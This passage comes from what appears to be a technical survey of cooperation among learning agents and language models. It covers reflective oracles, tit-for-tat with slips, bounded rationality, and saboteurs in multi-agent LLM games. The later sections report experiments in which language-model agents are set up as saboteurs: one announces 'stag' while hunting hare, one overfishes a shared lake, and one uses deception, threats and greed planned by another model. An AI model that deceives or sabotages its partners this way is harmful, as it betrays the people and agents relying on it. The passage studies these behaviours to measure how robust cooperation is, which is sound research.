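If two players each try to simulate the other, neither finishes, because A has to simulate B simulating A, and so on. Leike and colleagues avoid this by giving every player access to a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers only whether the probability that a given program outputs 1 is greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

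The random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A definite yes or a definite no would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so a random answer is correct.

An agent can choose its moves this way too. Let V_C and V_D be the values, on a scale from 0 to 1, that it expects from cooperating and defecting. The agent asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability

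(V_C − V_D + 1)/2

and cooperates if the answer is that this exceeds 1/2. With values of 0.6 and 0.4 the probability is 0.6, so the agent cooperates. If the two values are equal, the oracle may choose at random.

An agent that decides like this is a program with an oracle, so it belongs to the set of programs that the other agents consider possible. Leike and colleagues prove that the set contains every computable strategy and the best replies to a wide range of beliefs over the set, which solves the grain of truth problem. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because some strategies in the set randomise in ways that no deterministic strategy in it can match. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because it requires payoffs that can take any real value, and the oracle can make two expected values exactly equal.

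The 2016 paper did not fully prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's setting, where players know the game but not each other's strategies. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, supply that proof.

Ordinary Bayesian agents that don't know the game may also explore too little. An agent whose prior says that any departure from what it does now leads to zero reward forever will not test that belief, even if it is false. Leike and colleagues construct a pair of such agents for matching pennies. One plays a fixed repeating pattern and the other always shows the same side, so one agent wins two thirds of the rounds and the loser never changes its play. The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Agents that do this come arbitrarily close to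 best responses in the long run, even if they don't know at first that other players exist.

Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to embedded agents. They also prove that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use it. Embedded agents must also give every possible history a nonzero probability, including histories in which they do something they never expected to. Otherwise they couldn't work out what would follow from such an action.

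These results require a reflective oracle, which no program can compute. The best available substitute is a procedure that keeps revising its answers and eventually gets arbitrarily close to the oracle's, but there is no way to tell when they are close enough. An agent with a deadline therefore cannot know whether its current answer is accurate.

The players must also share the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They tentatively suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Different oracles can settle ties differently, so sharing one fixes in advance which of several consistent sets of expectations the players hold, which is closer to a built-in convention than to something they learn. The players are not told to cooperate, but they are given a common device for forming expectations, and two companies building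 agents separately would have no obvious way to provide one.

Predictive Policy Improvement, one of the two methods in the mixed-pool study, is a practical approximation of embedded agents. The theorems about ideal agents may be a reason to try such a method, but they don't guarantee that it will work.

### What each result requires

| Result | What the agent must be | What its partner must be | Tested or assumed? |
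|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners reach Pavlov | A learner that updates a table of estimates and starts out optimistic about cooperating | In the proof, a copy that uses the same table | Assumed in the proof; simulations with separate tables also reach cooperation for some payoffs and settings |
| Learning-aware agents cooperate | A maximiser of reward over its partner's whole course of learning | Sometimes a naive learner and sometimes another learning-aware agent | Tested, with partners built to fit; cooperation failed without naive partners |
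| Varied-partner training | A maximiser of its own reward that remembers the game and doesn't know whom it faces | Half the time a fixed strategy, half the time another learner | Tested in one game; removing the fixed strategies or revealing the partner led to defection |
| Embedded agents reach equilibrium | A Bayesian planner whose prior includes the true universe | Anything the prior allows for; for cooperation in a single round, an agent similar enough to it | Proved for ideal agents; experiments with foundation models measured cooperation, not whether the priors met the condition |
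| Mechanisms support cooperation | A player that best-responds after every possible history and expects the cooperative equilibrium | The same | Assumed in the theorem; six language models fell short of it to varying degrees |

Q-learners are not rational in the game theorist's sense. They have no beliefs about their partner and no model of the game, they don't plan, and they get out of mutual defection only by overestimating the value of cooperating. Yet with the right payoffs they settle on Pavlov strategies that are best responses to each other, so an observer who saw only those final moves might well take them for rational players.

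The theorem about mechanisms goes to the other extreme. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, then repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can each sustain that outcome, provided the repeated interactions are likely enough to continue. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that no player gains by deviating, even after play has departed from the equilibrium. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so rationality alone is not enough for cooperation. The players must also expect one another to choose the better equilibrium.

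CoopEval offers some evidence about the models' motives, but less about these expectations. GPT-5.2 classified the models' written reasoning, and the most common reasons for cooperating were the model's own payoff and equilibrium play. The low scores for reputation could mean that models expected others to defect, or that they failed to find the best reply to what they expected. Asking each model to predict its partner's move before making its own would help distinguish these explanations.

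## Does cooperation survive mistakes and limited reasoning?

The theorem about mechanisms assumes players that find a best response after every possible history. But real agents have limited memory, foresight and computing power, and they sometimes make a move they didn't intend, as when a policy that cooperates with probability 0.99 happens to defect. Mistakes mostly damage cooperation, though some strategies repair it quickly. Limited reasoning has less predictable effects, and can make cooperation possible in a game of known length.

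### One slip between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating and A defects by accident. In the next round B copies that defection, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They then take turns exploiting each other, and each averages a payoff of 0.5 a round instead of 1. The alternation continues until one of them makes another mistake, which is as likely to produce mutual defection as to restore mutual cooperation. Mutual defection also lasts until the next mistake, which starts the alternation again.

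For any slip probability above zero and below one, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes in the long run. Tit-for-tat only swaps the two players' moves from one round to the next, and a slip is as likely to turn cooperation into defection as the reverse, so neither favours any outcome. Each player averages (1 − 1 + 2 + 0)/4 = 0.5, the same as if both had chosen every move by tossing a coin. Rarer slips only delay the damage. If each player slips 1% of the time, the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average, and at 0.1% it comes after about 500.

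Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and it recovers from mistakes by still cooperating with some probability g after a defection. When one of two Pavlov players slips, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The table gives average payoffs per round when every player using the listed strategy slips 1% of the time and the constant defector never slips.

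| Strategy | Paired with a copy of itself | Constant defector's payoff against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Generous, g = 10% | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Generous, g = 1/3 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Generous, g = 1/2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Pavlov | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A little forgiveness undoes most of the damage from mistakes, but too much lets defectors exploit it. At g = 1/2, a player who always defects earns slightly more than one who cooperates, so g has to stay a little below 1/2. Pavlov is also too forgiving with these payoffs. Both strategies could be more forgiving without being exploited if cooperation were worth more to the partner. When a cooperator gives up 1 and the other player gains 3, the limit on g rises to about 2/3.

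### Inferring what the partner meant

Generous tit-for-tat forgives at a fixed rate, whether the defection comes from a long-standing cooperator or a stranger. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that treats the two differently. Their Bayesian Reciprocator tries to work out what its partner cares about, and it chooses the action that maximises

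own payoff + Σ (other player's payoff × belief that this player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator).

In a game where the giver loses 1 and the other player gains 3, giving is therefore worth 3b − 1, where b is that belief, so the agent gives if b is above 1/3. The agent updates b by Bayes' rule, comparing how likely each type of player was to make the observed move, allowing for slips.

Suppose that players slip 5% of the time. The agent starts 50% confident that its partner is a Reciprocator, 25% confident that it is a selfish type, which never means to give, and 25% confident that it is an altruistic type, which always does.

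| What the partner has done | Belief that it is a Reciprocator | Does the agent give? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | Yes |
| Kept once | 9% | No |
| Given twice | 67% | Yes |
| Given twice, then kept once | 66% | Yes |

A refusal ends cooperation if it comes early but barely matters after two gifts, because by then it is much more likely to be a mistake than a sign of selfishness. The belief that the partner is a Reciprocator levels off near 67% because an altruist would have given too. Only a situation in which a Reciprocator would refuse can distinguish the two.

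The agent also has to distinguish selfish refusals from justified ones. If Alice refuses Bob after he refused her, she may be a Reciprocator who now thinks Bob is selfish. Bob must therefore keep track of what Alice believes about him, what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this endless chain by having each player work out what an outsider would believe after seeing only the events that both players saw, and assume that the other player believes the same.

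The Reciprocator was tested in simulated evolution, where types that earned more spread through a population. In one setting, every encounter was a new game with its own options, costs and benefits, and the rivals were selfish and altruistic types. When pairs met for nine rounds, the Reciprocator beat the selfish type as long as players made mistakes less than 30% of the time. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation among the simpler strategies, including generous tit-for-tat and Pavlov, broke down once the mistake rate exceeded 10%. The Reciprocator sustained cooperation at two to three times that rate.

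Cooperation suffers more when players misperceive a move than when they make the wrong move by accident. When players met only once but could watch one another's encounters, the Reciprocator tolerated accidental slips in over 20% of moves, but selfish players won once players misperceived 7.5% of moves. Everyone sees the same wrong move after a slip, whereas a misperception leaves two players with different records, each assuming that the other's matches its own.

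These results depend on convenient assumptions. The agent knows how often players make mistakes, and its prior includes every type in the tournament, so the grain-of-truth condition is met from the start. It also assumes that players with preferences choose whatever is best in the current game, without planning ahead. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that the agent's behaviour "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it", but a selfish player that planned ahead could imitate it until the last round and then defect.

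The Reciprocator's designers also built in its concern for its partner's payoff. Evolution in the simulations selected players only on their own payoffs, so the results show that conditional concern for others can benefit the player who has it, but not that self-interested learners would develop it.

### When a partner's experiments look like betrayal

Learners also make stray moves on purpose when they explore. This can be a problem even in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Let r_c be the payoff for hunting the stag together, r_s the payoff for hunting it alone, and r_h the payoff for hunting a hare, which doesn't depend on the partner. If the partner hunts the stag with probability q, joining it is better when

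q > (r_h − r_s)/(r_c − r_s).

With payoffs of 5, −5 and 2, the threshold is 7/10, so a partner that hunts the stag 80% of the time is worth joining. But in a sample of ten rounds, such a partner has a 12% chance of hunting the stag six times or fewer, which would make the hare look better.

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Price of Paranoia* that cooperation can collapse when a learner mistakes its partner's exploration for a change of policy. The learner then hunts the stag less often, which gives its partner reason to do the same. Once both are below the threshold, hunting hares is the better reply, and ordinary learning pushes them further down. Ganguly and colleagues describe the collapse as irreversible, but their formula for the decline approaches the threshold without ever crossing it, so the learners cross it only after an unlucky run of rounds. Barfuss and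 Meylahn found that such chance fluctuations helped their learners escape mutual defection. Whether the fluctuations help or harm cooperation depends on whether they more easily disrupt mutual defection or mutual cooperation.

Ganguly and colleagues show that making the learner averse to risk, which an engineer might do to protect it, backfires because only the stag is risky. Suppose the learner subtracts a fifth of the standard deviation from each option's average payoff. The hare always pays 2, so its value stays the same, while the stag's value falls. The threshold for choosing the stag then rises from 0.70 to about 0.78, and the learner gives up on partners it would have done better to join.

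Their proposed remedy is to make the learner cautious about updating its policy. It keeps a running estimate p of how often its partner cooperates, and multiplies each update that follows a stag hunt by

1/(1 + β p(1 − p)).

The product p(1 − p) is largest when the partner is least predictable. With β = 1 and p = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.83, so the learner reacts about a sixth less strongly to the outcome of a stag hunt. Its updates after hunting a hare stay the same.

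According to Ganguly and colleagues, this lowers the threshold for cooperation. Their formula reduces it from 0.70 to about 0.68 in this game, although the paper lists 0.58. Even the smaller reduction depends on what the learner compares its rewards with. If it uses the average reward of its current policy, the multiplier slows learning but can't change its direction. If it uses an average of past rewards, the multiplier can help it keep cooperating after a good spell but make cooperation harder to rebuild after a bad one. With a past average of 4 and a partner that now cooperates 68% of the time, the stag falls short of the average by 2.2 and the hare by 2. The multiplier shrinks the stag's shortfall to 1.8, so the learner favours the stag. With a past average of 0 and a partner that cooperates 72% of the time, the stag beats the average by 2.2 and the hare by 2. The multiplier shrinks the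 stag's advantage to 1.83, so the learner favours the hare.

In the main experiment, learners with the remedy settled on stable cooperation, and they still hunted the stag more than 92% of the time when heavy noise was added to the partner's strategy. Ordinary learners hunted it about 63% of the time without that noise and 75% with it. However, the partner played a randomly drawn strategy that changed at every step instead of learning, so the experiment didn't include the feedback between two learners that, according to the theory, causes the collapse. With the payoffs above, if such a partner hunts the stag half the time on average, hunting the stag is worth 0 and hunting the hare is worth 2, so a learner that keeps hunting the stag is making a mistake.

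Another comparison is evidence against the paper's account. With 40% partner noise, ordinary learners still cooperated more than 90% of the time, while learners with β set to 1 or 2 fell to about 50%. Ganguly and colleagues present this as evidence against aversion to risky returns. But as they define β when describing their method, positive values apply the remedy, and they call the same setting both "risk-seeking" and "risk-averse" in different places. The argument about risky returns is sound, but the experiments give little reason to trust the remedy.

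### Agents that usually choose the better move

Slips at a fixed rate are a crude model of limited reasoning, because people and programs make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Economists often use the logit response instead, a form of what they call quantal response. An agent chooses action a with probability

exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(a′)),

where U is the payoff and the sum covers all available actions. Here β measures rationality. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best response. In a single prisoner's dilemma defecting is better by 1, so the agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^β), which is 50% at β = 0, 27% at β = 1 and 5% at β = 3. Less rational agents cooperate more in this game, but only because they err more.

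In *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026) applied this rule to stag hunts on networks. Each agent either attempts a joint task or stays out. For each neighbour, an agent that attempts the task gets 1 − θ if the neighbour joins in and −θ if not, while an agent that stays out gets 0. Attempting is therefore worthwhile if more than a fraction θ of the agent's neighbours take part. At each step, one randomly chosen agent makes a logit response to its neighbours' latest moves.

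Wang and colleagues prove that greater rationality and additional links both make the group more likely to be in one particular state in the long run. For 14 agents with β = 5 and θ = 0.3, the lower bound on the chance that all are attempting the task is 78% if each agent has four neighbours and over 99% if each has eight. For a fixed number of links, spreading them evenly works best, at least when rationality is low or, under some technical conditions, when the network is very large.

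If θ is below 1/2, the group favours the state in which everyone attempts the task. If θ is above 1/2, it favours the state in which everyone stays out, even though all would be better off attempting the task together. The stag hunt with payoffs of 5, −5 and 2 has a threshold of 0.7, so more rational and better-connected agents would settle more reliably on hunting hares.

Extra links also help partly because Wang and colleagues define an agent's payoff as a sum over its neighbours. Doubling the number of neighbours therefore doubles what is at stake in each choice, and logit agents err less when more is at stake. If payoffs were averages instead, the lower bound would not depend on the number of neighbours.

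### A small doubt about the partner

Limited reasoning can also help cooperation. The clearest cases are games of known length, where backward induction leads fully rational players to defect from the start. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) asked what happens if one player, B, thinks there is a small probability q that the other, A, can play only tit-for-tat.

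Suppose A is in fact rational, B has just cooperated, and n rounds remain. If A defects now, B learns that A isn't the tit-for-tat type. Both then defect for the rest of the game, so A gets at most 2 in total. If A goes on imitating tit-for-tat, B's doubt survives. B can then secure about q for each remaining round by cooperating until A defects, and A, by copying B's moves, ends up within 3 points of whatever B gets. When Kreps and colleagues add up these bounds, A's total from imitating comes to at least q(n − 2) − 6. This is more than 2 if

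n > 8/q + 2.

A rational A therefore plays tit-for-tat for certain while more than 802 rounds remain if q = 1%, or more than 82 if q = 10%. These numbers overstate how much defection to expect, because Kreps and colleagues did not try to find the tightest bounds.

This result is stronger than the earlier calculation with grim trigger, which fixed the partner's behaviour, because here the partner may be rational and pretending not to be. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has a ceiling that depends on q but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players must cooperate most of the time. This holds in every sequential equilibrium, meaning one in which each player's plan is optimal from every point onwards, given beliefs that fit the play so far.

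Even if B knows that A is rational, A still has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat if A isn't sure that B knows, and B has a reason to act as if fooled. Further levels of uncertainty have the same effect. Cooperation until near the end is rational as long as it isn't common knowledge that A is not a tit-for-tat player. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to make cooperation possible.

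Only some kinds of doubt about a partner support cooperation, however. A small chance that the partner always cooperates gives no reason to cooperate, since such a partner never retaliates against defection. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who may enjoy mutual cooperation. If only one player's enjoyment is in doubt, both defect throughout. If both players' enjoyment is in doubt, a cooperative equilibrium exists, but so do equilibria without lasting cooperation.

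Experiments with people fit the theory fairly well. *Rational Cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1993) reports strong support for the predicted pattern. It also reports that people already had some "homemade altruism", so not everyone who cooperated was imitating a cooperator.

In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) simulated evolution in games of fixed length and found that cooperation could last for long periods but that defectors eventually wiped it out. He attributed cooperation's success in Robert Axelrod's simulation to a restricted set of strategies, which had removed the equilibrium in which everyone defects.

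### Players that cannot count to the end

Restricting the strategies can also represent a real limit on the players. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Abraham Neyman models the players as finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines a move, and the partner's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for each move. A strategy that cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the hundredth needs about a hundred states, because it has to count the rounds.

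If neither player can count to the last round, neither can plan to defect in it, and backward induction cannot start. Neyman's theorem, which he restates in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, also covers players with enough states to count. For any whole number k and a long enough game of T rounds, if both players have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which payoffs come within 1/k of those for full cooperation. With k = 10, the players could have far more states than there are rounds and still come within 0.1 of the payoffs for full cooperation. This is possible because the equilibrium can require play so complicated that it uses up the states a player would need for counting.

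Neyman also shows that once the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the game, the equilibria are the same as for unlimited players, who defect in every round. With fewer states, always defecting is still an equilibrium, so limited memory allows cooperation but does not lead players to it.

If the networks in the mixed-pool study couldn't recognise the last round, it was probably because training did little to reward counting. Lack of memory is a less likely explanation, since their 128-number summaries could in principle encode a count to 100.

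### Agents that stop recalculating

A player may also do better by choosing a goal and sticking to it. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) call this "will" in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. A willed agent moves steadily closer to its target, even if the costs and benefits change.

Huang and colleagues simulated hunters on a 20-by-20 grid. One hunter can catch a hare alone, but a stag requires several hunters in the same place. The rational agents watch the others move, infer where they are heading, and simulate possible futures before every step. When a stag required four hunters, the researchers also let agents plan less often and pursue their latest target in between. The scores are average group payoffs (higher is better) for two values of each hunter's share of a stag. A hare is worth 1.

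| How often agents plan | Share of 10 | Share of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 0.607 | 0.716 |
| Every second step | 0.577 | 0.700 |
| Every tenth step | 0.505 | 0.724 |
| Once, at the start | 0.510 | 0.782 |

With the larger reward, agents that planned once did better than agents that planned constantly. Huang and colleagues explain that constant planners overreact to noise in one another's movements and abandon a shared hunt too early, while a committed agent is predictable, so others can rely on it. With the smaller reward, agents that planned once did worse. The middle rows don't fit this explanation very well, because planning half as often or a tenth as often made little difference at the larger reward. Alternatively, a plan made before anyone has moved may mainly reflect the size of the reward, which would send nearly everyone after stags when the reward is 50.

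In other simulations, the researchers gave some agents the stag as a permanent target. These committed agents lowered the group's payoff when a stag needed only two hunters, since flexible agents could manage that by themselves. They helped most when it needed five or six. With seven or more, a few committed agents achieved nothing, and the group needed a larger core of them. Because the researchers built in the cooperative goal, these simulations are better evidence of how commitment spreads cooperation than of where cooperation comes from.

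In mixed groups, the most committed agents also usually earned less than the least committed. Huang and colleagues show mathematically that in a prisoner's dilemma the rational agents all defect, however many committed cooperators there are, because they only want to take advantage of them. Commitment can start cooperation in a stag hunt because there it makes others want to join.

### What a limit costs

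A measure of irrationality makes it easier to compare these cases. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) define an action's rational value loss as the value of the best available action minus the value of the one the agent took. They add up these losses over a whole course of play and split the total into two parts, one caused by differences between the world and the training environment and the other by the learning algorithm. They tested the measure only on single agents in two simple grid worlds, but the idea also applies to games if the partner's strategy is fixed.

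In a prisoner's dilemma of exactly 100 rounds against grim trigger, the best reply is to cooperate 99 times and then defect, which earns 101. A player that can't count the rounds, and so cooperates throughout, earns 100, a loss of 1. A player that considers only the current round defects from the start and earns 2, a loss of 99. Both players have limited reasoning, but being unable to look ahead does far more harm here than being unable to count.

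The measure doesn't show how well a pair does together. Two players who defect in all 100 rounds have no loss, since each is playing a best response to the other, but they earn 0 each. Two players who can't count the rounds and use grim trigger lose 1 each by this measure but earn 100 each. Limits of this kind help because they remove a small temptation to defect that would otherwise unravel cooperation throughout the game. Limits hurt when they stop a player from looking ahead, which removes the reason to cooperate, or from telling a mistake from a deliberate defection, which removes the means of restoring cooperation.

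Being unable to count rounds also helps only if both players share the limit. If only one can count, that player defects in the last round and earns 101, while the other gets 98. The loss is small in a single game, but in a population where higher earners spread, players that can count have an advantage. Once they are common, they have reason to defect a round earlier.

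## Does cooperation survive adversarial or irrational agents?

Agents that make mistakes, or that can't count to the last round, still respond to rewards and punishments. Other agents ignore incentives, want something other than their own payoff, or pursue that payoff at everyone else's expense. Each of these three kinds prevents a different way of achieving cooperation, and all three do more damage in groups than in pairs.

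### Four kinds of problem agent

A selfish exploiter wants the highest payoff it can get, so retaliation works on it because punishment lowers its payoff. Cooperation that depends on adapting to a partner fails, since an agent that always plays its best response will accept an extorter's terms. If the agent is still learning, a shaper can lead it to an even worse result, as Garcia Segura and colleagues showed. Cooperation based on similarity also fails if the exploiter can fake the similarity, and models that cooperate based on a similarity score generated by coin tosses would be easy to fool.

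An agent that wants to do harm is harder to deter. Suppose it values an outcome at its own payoff minus s times its partner's. Mutual cooperation is then worth 1 − s to it, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 2 + s. Grim trigger keeps it cooperating only if (1 − s)/(1 − γ) is at least 2 + s, which means

γ ≥ (1 + 2s)/(2 + s).

The threshold is 1/2 for an agent with no malice, 0.8 at s = 1/2, and 1 at s = 1, where the agent values its partner's loss as much as its own gain. Such an agent will defect however long the game is likely to last, and retaliation doesn't deter it because it doesn't mind mutual defection.

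Another agent may be committed to one action regardless of the payoff, perhaps because of a bug or a fixed program, and incentives can't change its behavior. The extortion strategy that cooperates with probability 0.8 after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects, earns nothing against a constant defector, and changing its demands would not help. LOLA would keep calculating how to influence the other agent's learning update, even though that agent never updates.

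A random agent cooperates half the time regardless of earlier moves. Reciprocity fails here because the agent's last move doesn't predict its next one. Tit-for-tat keeps rewarding and punishing it and earns 0.5 a round. Always defecting earns 1 a round, the same as mutual cooperation, but the random agent then loses 0.5 a round.

Adversarial and irrational agents can be difficult to tell apart. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes faulty agents, which follow the protocol but make errors, from adversarial ones, and assumes that other agents can't tell which is which. An agent therefore often has to respond to a defection before it knows whether its partner is faulty or adversarial.

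### Constant defectors in pairs

Suppose a share f of a population always defects and the rest play tit-for-tat. Players meet at random in pairs and play n rounds. A tit-for-tat player gets n in total from a partner of its own kind and −1 from a defector, which exploits it once. A defector gets 2 from a tit-for-tat player and 0 from another defector. Tit-for-tat earns more on average if

(1 − f)n − f > 2(1 − f), or f < (n − 2)/(n − 1).

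For ten rounds the limit is 8/9, so tit-for-tat does better than defection until defectors outnumber it eight to one.

Tit-for-tat players can outscore defectors and still score far less than they would without them. If half the population defects, a tit-for-tat player averages 4.5 over ten rounds and a defector averages 1, whereas everyone would average 10 if there were no defectors. Close to the limit, tit-for-tat players and defectors both average about 0.2. The limit also applies only to defectors that never adapt. An exploiter that knows the length of the game can earn 11 against tit-for-tat by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth.

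*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma moved towards defection against strategies that mostly defected. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment also defend themselves against defectors, and they lose very little by doing so. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reports that these agents earned 82.0 a round against a constant defector in the negotiation game Split No-Comm. Defecting throughout would have earned 82.5, while unconditional cooperators earned 68.3.

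### The same defectors in groups

In a two-player game, a player that stops cooperating hurts only the partner that defected, but in a public goods game it hurts everyone. Suppose four players each contribute 1 or nothing, and the total is doubled and divided equally. Each player nets 1 a round if all contribute and 0 if nobody does. If one player free-rides, it nets 1.5 and the other three net 0.5 each. Those three can either keep contributing while the free-rider earns three times as much, or stop, which leaves all four with 0.

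Suppose the cooperators are strict and stop contributing for good as soon as anyone fails to contribute. In a group of N, contributing in the first round costs a player 1 − 2/N. In return, it gets 1 in each of the n − 1 later rounds if the other N − 1 players are all strict cooperators too. Strict cooperators therefore earn more than constant defectors if

(n − 1)(1 − f)^(N − 1) > 1 − 2/N.

The table applies this to ten rounds. The row for pairs uses the prisoner's dilemma above.

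| Group size | Chance that a player's partners include no defector, if 10% of players defect | Share of defectors below which strict cooperators earn more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 89% |
| 4 | 73% | 62% |
| 16 | 21% | 14% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 3% |

More tolerant cooperators sustain cooperation in the group, but they also keep rewarding the free-rider. Willis and colleagues found both tolerant and strict strategies among the programs that language models wrote for four-player public goods games. The collective programs by Claude and GPT were closest to a rule that contributes if at least one other player did so in the last round. Gemini's were closest to a rule that contributes only if all three other players did.

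Fining only the free-rider would avoid the problem, but somebody has to pay to impose the fine. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models this option in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), and point out that a rational player might prefer to leave the punishing to others, which makes punishment a social dilemma too.

The damage also depends on how many cooperators the group needs. A group can succeed despite quite a few defectors if half its members are enough to avert a disaster, as in one of Willis and colleagues' games, but a single defector prevents success if everyone must cooperate.

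### A liar and a coin-flipper in the stag hunt

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) tested a game of this last kind. Four language models played a stag hunt for five rounds. A player who hunted the stag got 10 if all four did and 0 otherwise, while a player who hunted a hare always got 3. Before each move, every player broadcast one word.

With no saboteur, all four players hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. The researchers then made one player announce "stag" every time and hunt a hare. Joint hunts fell to 0%, but the rules of the game guarantee that, so it is not evidence about the models. Among the other players, 98% hunted the stag in the first round and 43% in the second. The 38% who still hunted it in the last round each gave up 3 points for no possible gain.

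Another saboteur also announced "stag" but hunted a hare only half the time. The other three players should all have kept hunting the stag, which would have earned them an average of 5 a round. Instead, the share of them hunting it fell from 97% to 48%, and they averaged 2.37, less than the 3 they could have had from hares. After a single betrayal, the players could not have known whether they faced this saboteur or the constant liar, with whom persisting was a mistake.

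El Mir and colleagues divide the models into those that usually give up for good after a betrayal and those that usually persist, and describe this division as stable. GPT-4o is hard to classify because it gave up for good in all 27 trials in groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five and six.

### A greedy newcomer at the lake

Several studies of saboteurs use GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishing version, agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses.

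Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to reach an understanding, then added a fifth prompted to maximise its own profit regardless of the others. Across fishing and two similar settings, the share of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average gain fell from 66.0 to 34.8 units. In one run the group persuaded the newcomer to take less, which suggests it was selfish but not committed to greed. Cooperation was already fragile, since nearly half of the groups without such a newcomer collapsed.

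Later models cooperate better but remain vulnerable to sabotage. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five plans for a saboteur, chose the most effective, and revised it after every turn. The saboteur used one of six behaviours: greed, deception, threats, punishment, seizing an early advantage or panic buying. Groups of four GPT-5-mini agents with no saboteur preserved the resource for 12 rounds in every run. When one of the four was a saboteur, the resource lasted 6.0 rounds on average and survived to the end in 20% of runs.

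The others could sometimes have saved the lake by catching less. Suppose the saboteur takes 25 tons a month and the other three take 10 each. The stock falls from 100 to 90, 70 and then 30 tons, which is too little for the fourth month's catch. If the three took 8 tons each instead, the stock would last indefinitely, but the saboteur would earn about three times as much as each of them. An agent that wanted to do harm could then take even more.

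Punishment did the least damage of the six behaviours because the saboteur cooperated until another agent broke the rule it had set. Under one such plan, a grim trigger strategy for a lake, the saboteur would take 40 units in every round after any agent took more than 8. Carrying out that threat would ruin the agents that had kept to the limit as well as the one that had exceeded it.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested no defences, so their results measure the damage a saboteur does to a group whose members can only talk and adjust their own catch.

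### When a stubborn few change a convention

Stubborn agents can also change what a group does without exploiting anyone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired language-model agents at random and had each pick a name from a list. Both agents gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last few encounters, and the prompt didn't mention that they belonged to a larger population. Populations of 24 still settled on a single name, usually within 15 rounds.

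The researchers then added agents that always used a rival name. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B to 67% with Llama-2-70B. The population with the lowest threshold had 48 agents, so 2% was a single agent.

Payoffs alone can't explain such a low threshold. An agent that calculated its expected points would switch only if more than half its partners used the new name. The thresholds seem to depend largely on which name a model favours, and populations of Llama-3.1-70B abandoned the less favoured name even without stubborn agents.

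The experiment uses a coordination game, not a social dilemma. No player gains by using a different name from their partner, and a group that has switched names is no worse off. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, a few players who always cooperate couldn't convert the rest, since each convert would earn more by defecting again. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a minority can switch a group from one convention to another, but weak evidence about whether it can create or destroy cooperation that requires players to give up some of their payoff.

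### Strangers, including people

Agents that cooperate with their training partners may do badly with others. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) compared small trained networks in a game about harvesting a shared resource. Networks trained on the group's reward scored 51.2 to 65.7 among themselves, but with unfamiliar partners they scored 16.4 to 24.5 in one test and 5.5 to 13.4 in another. Networks trained on their own reward scored about 16 in all three settings, which was better than the group-trained networks did in the last one.

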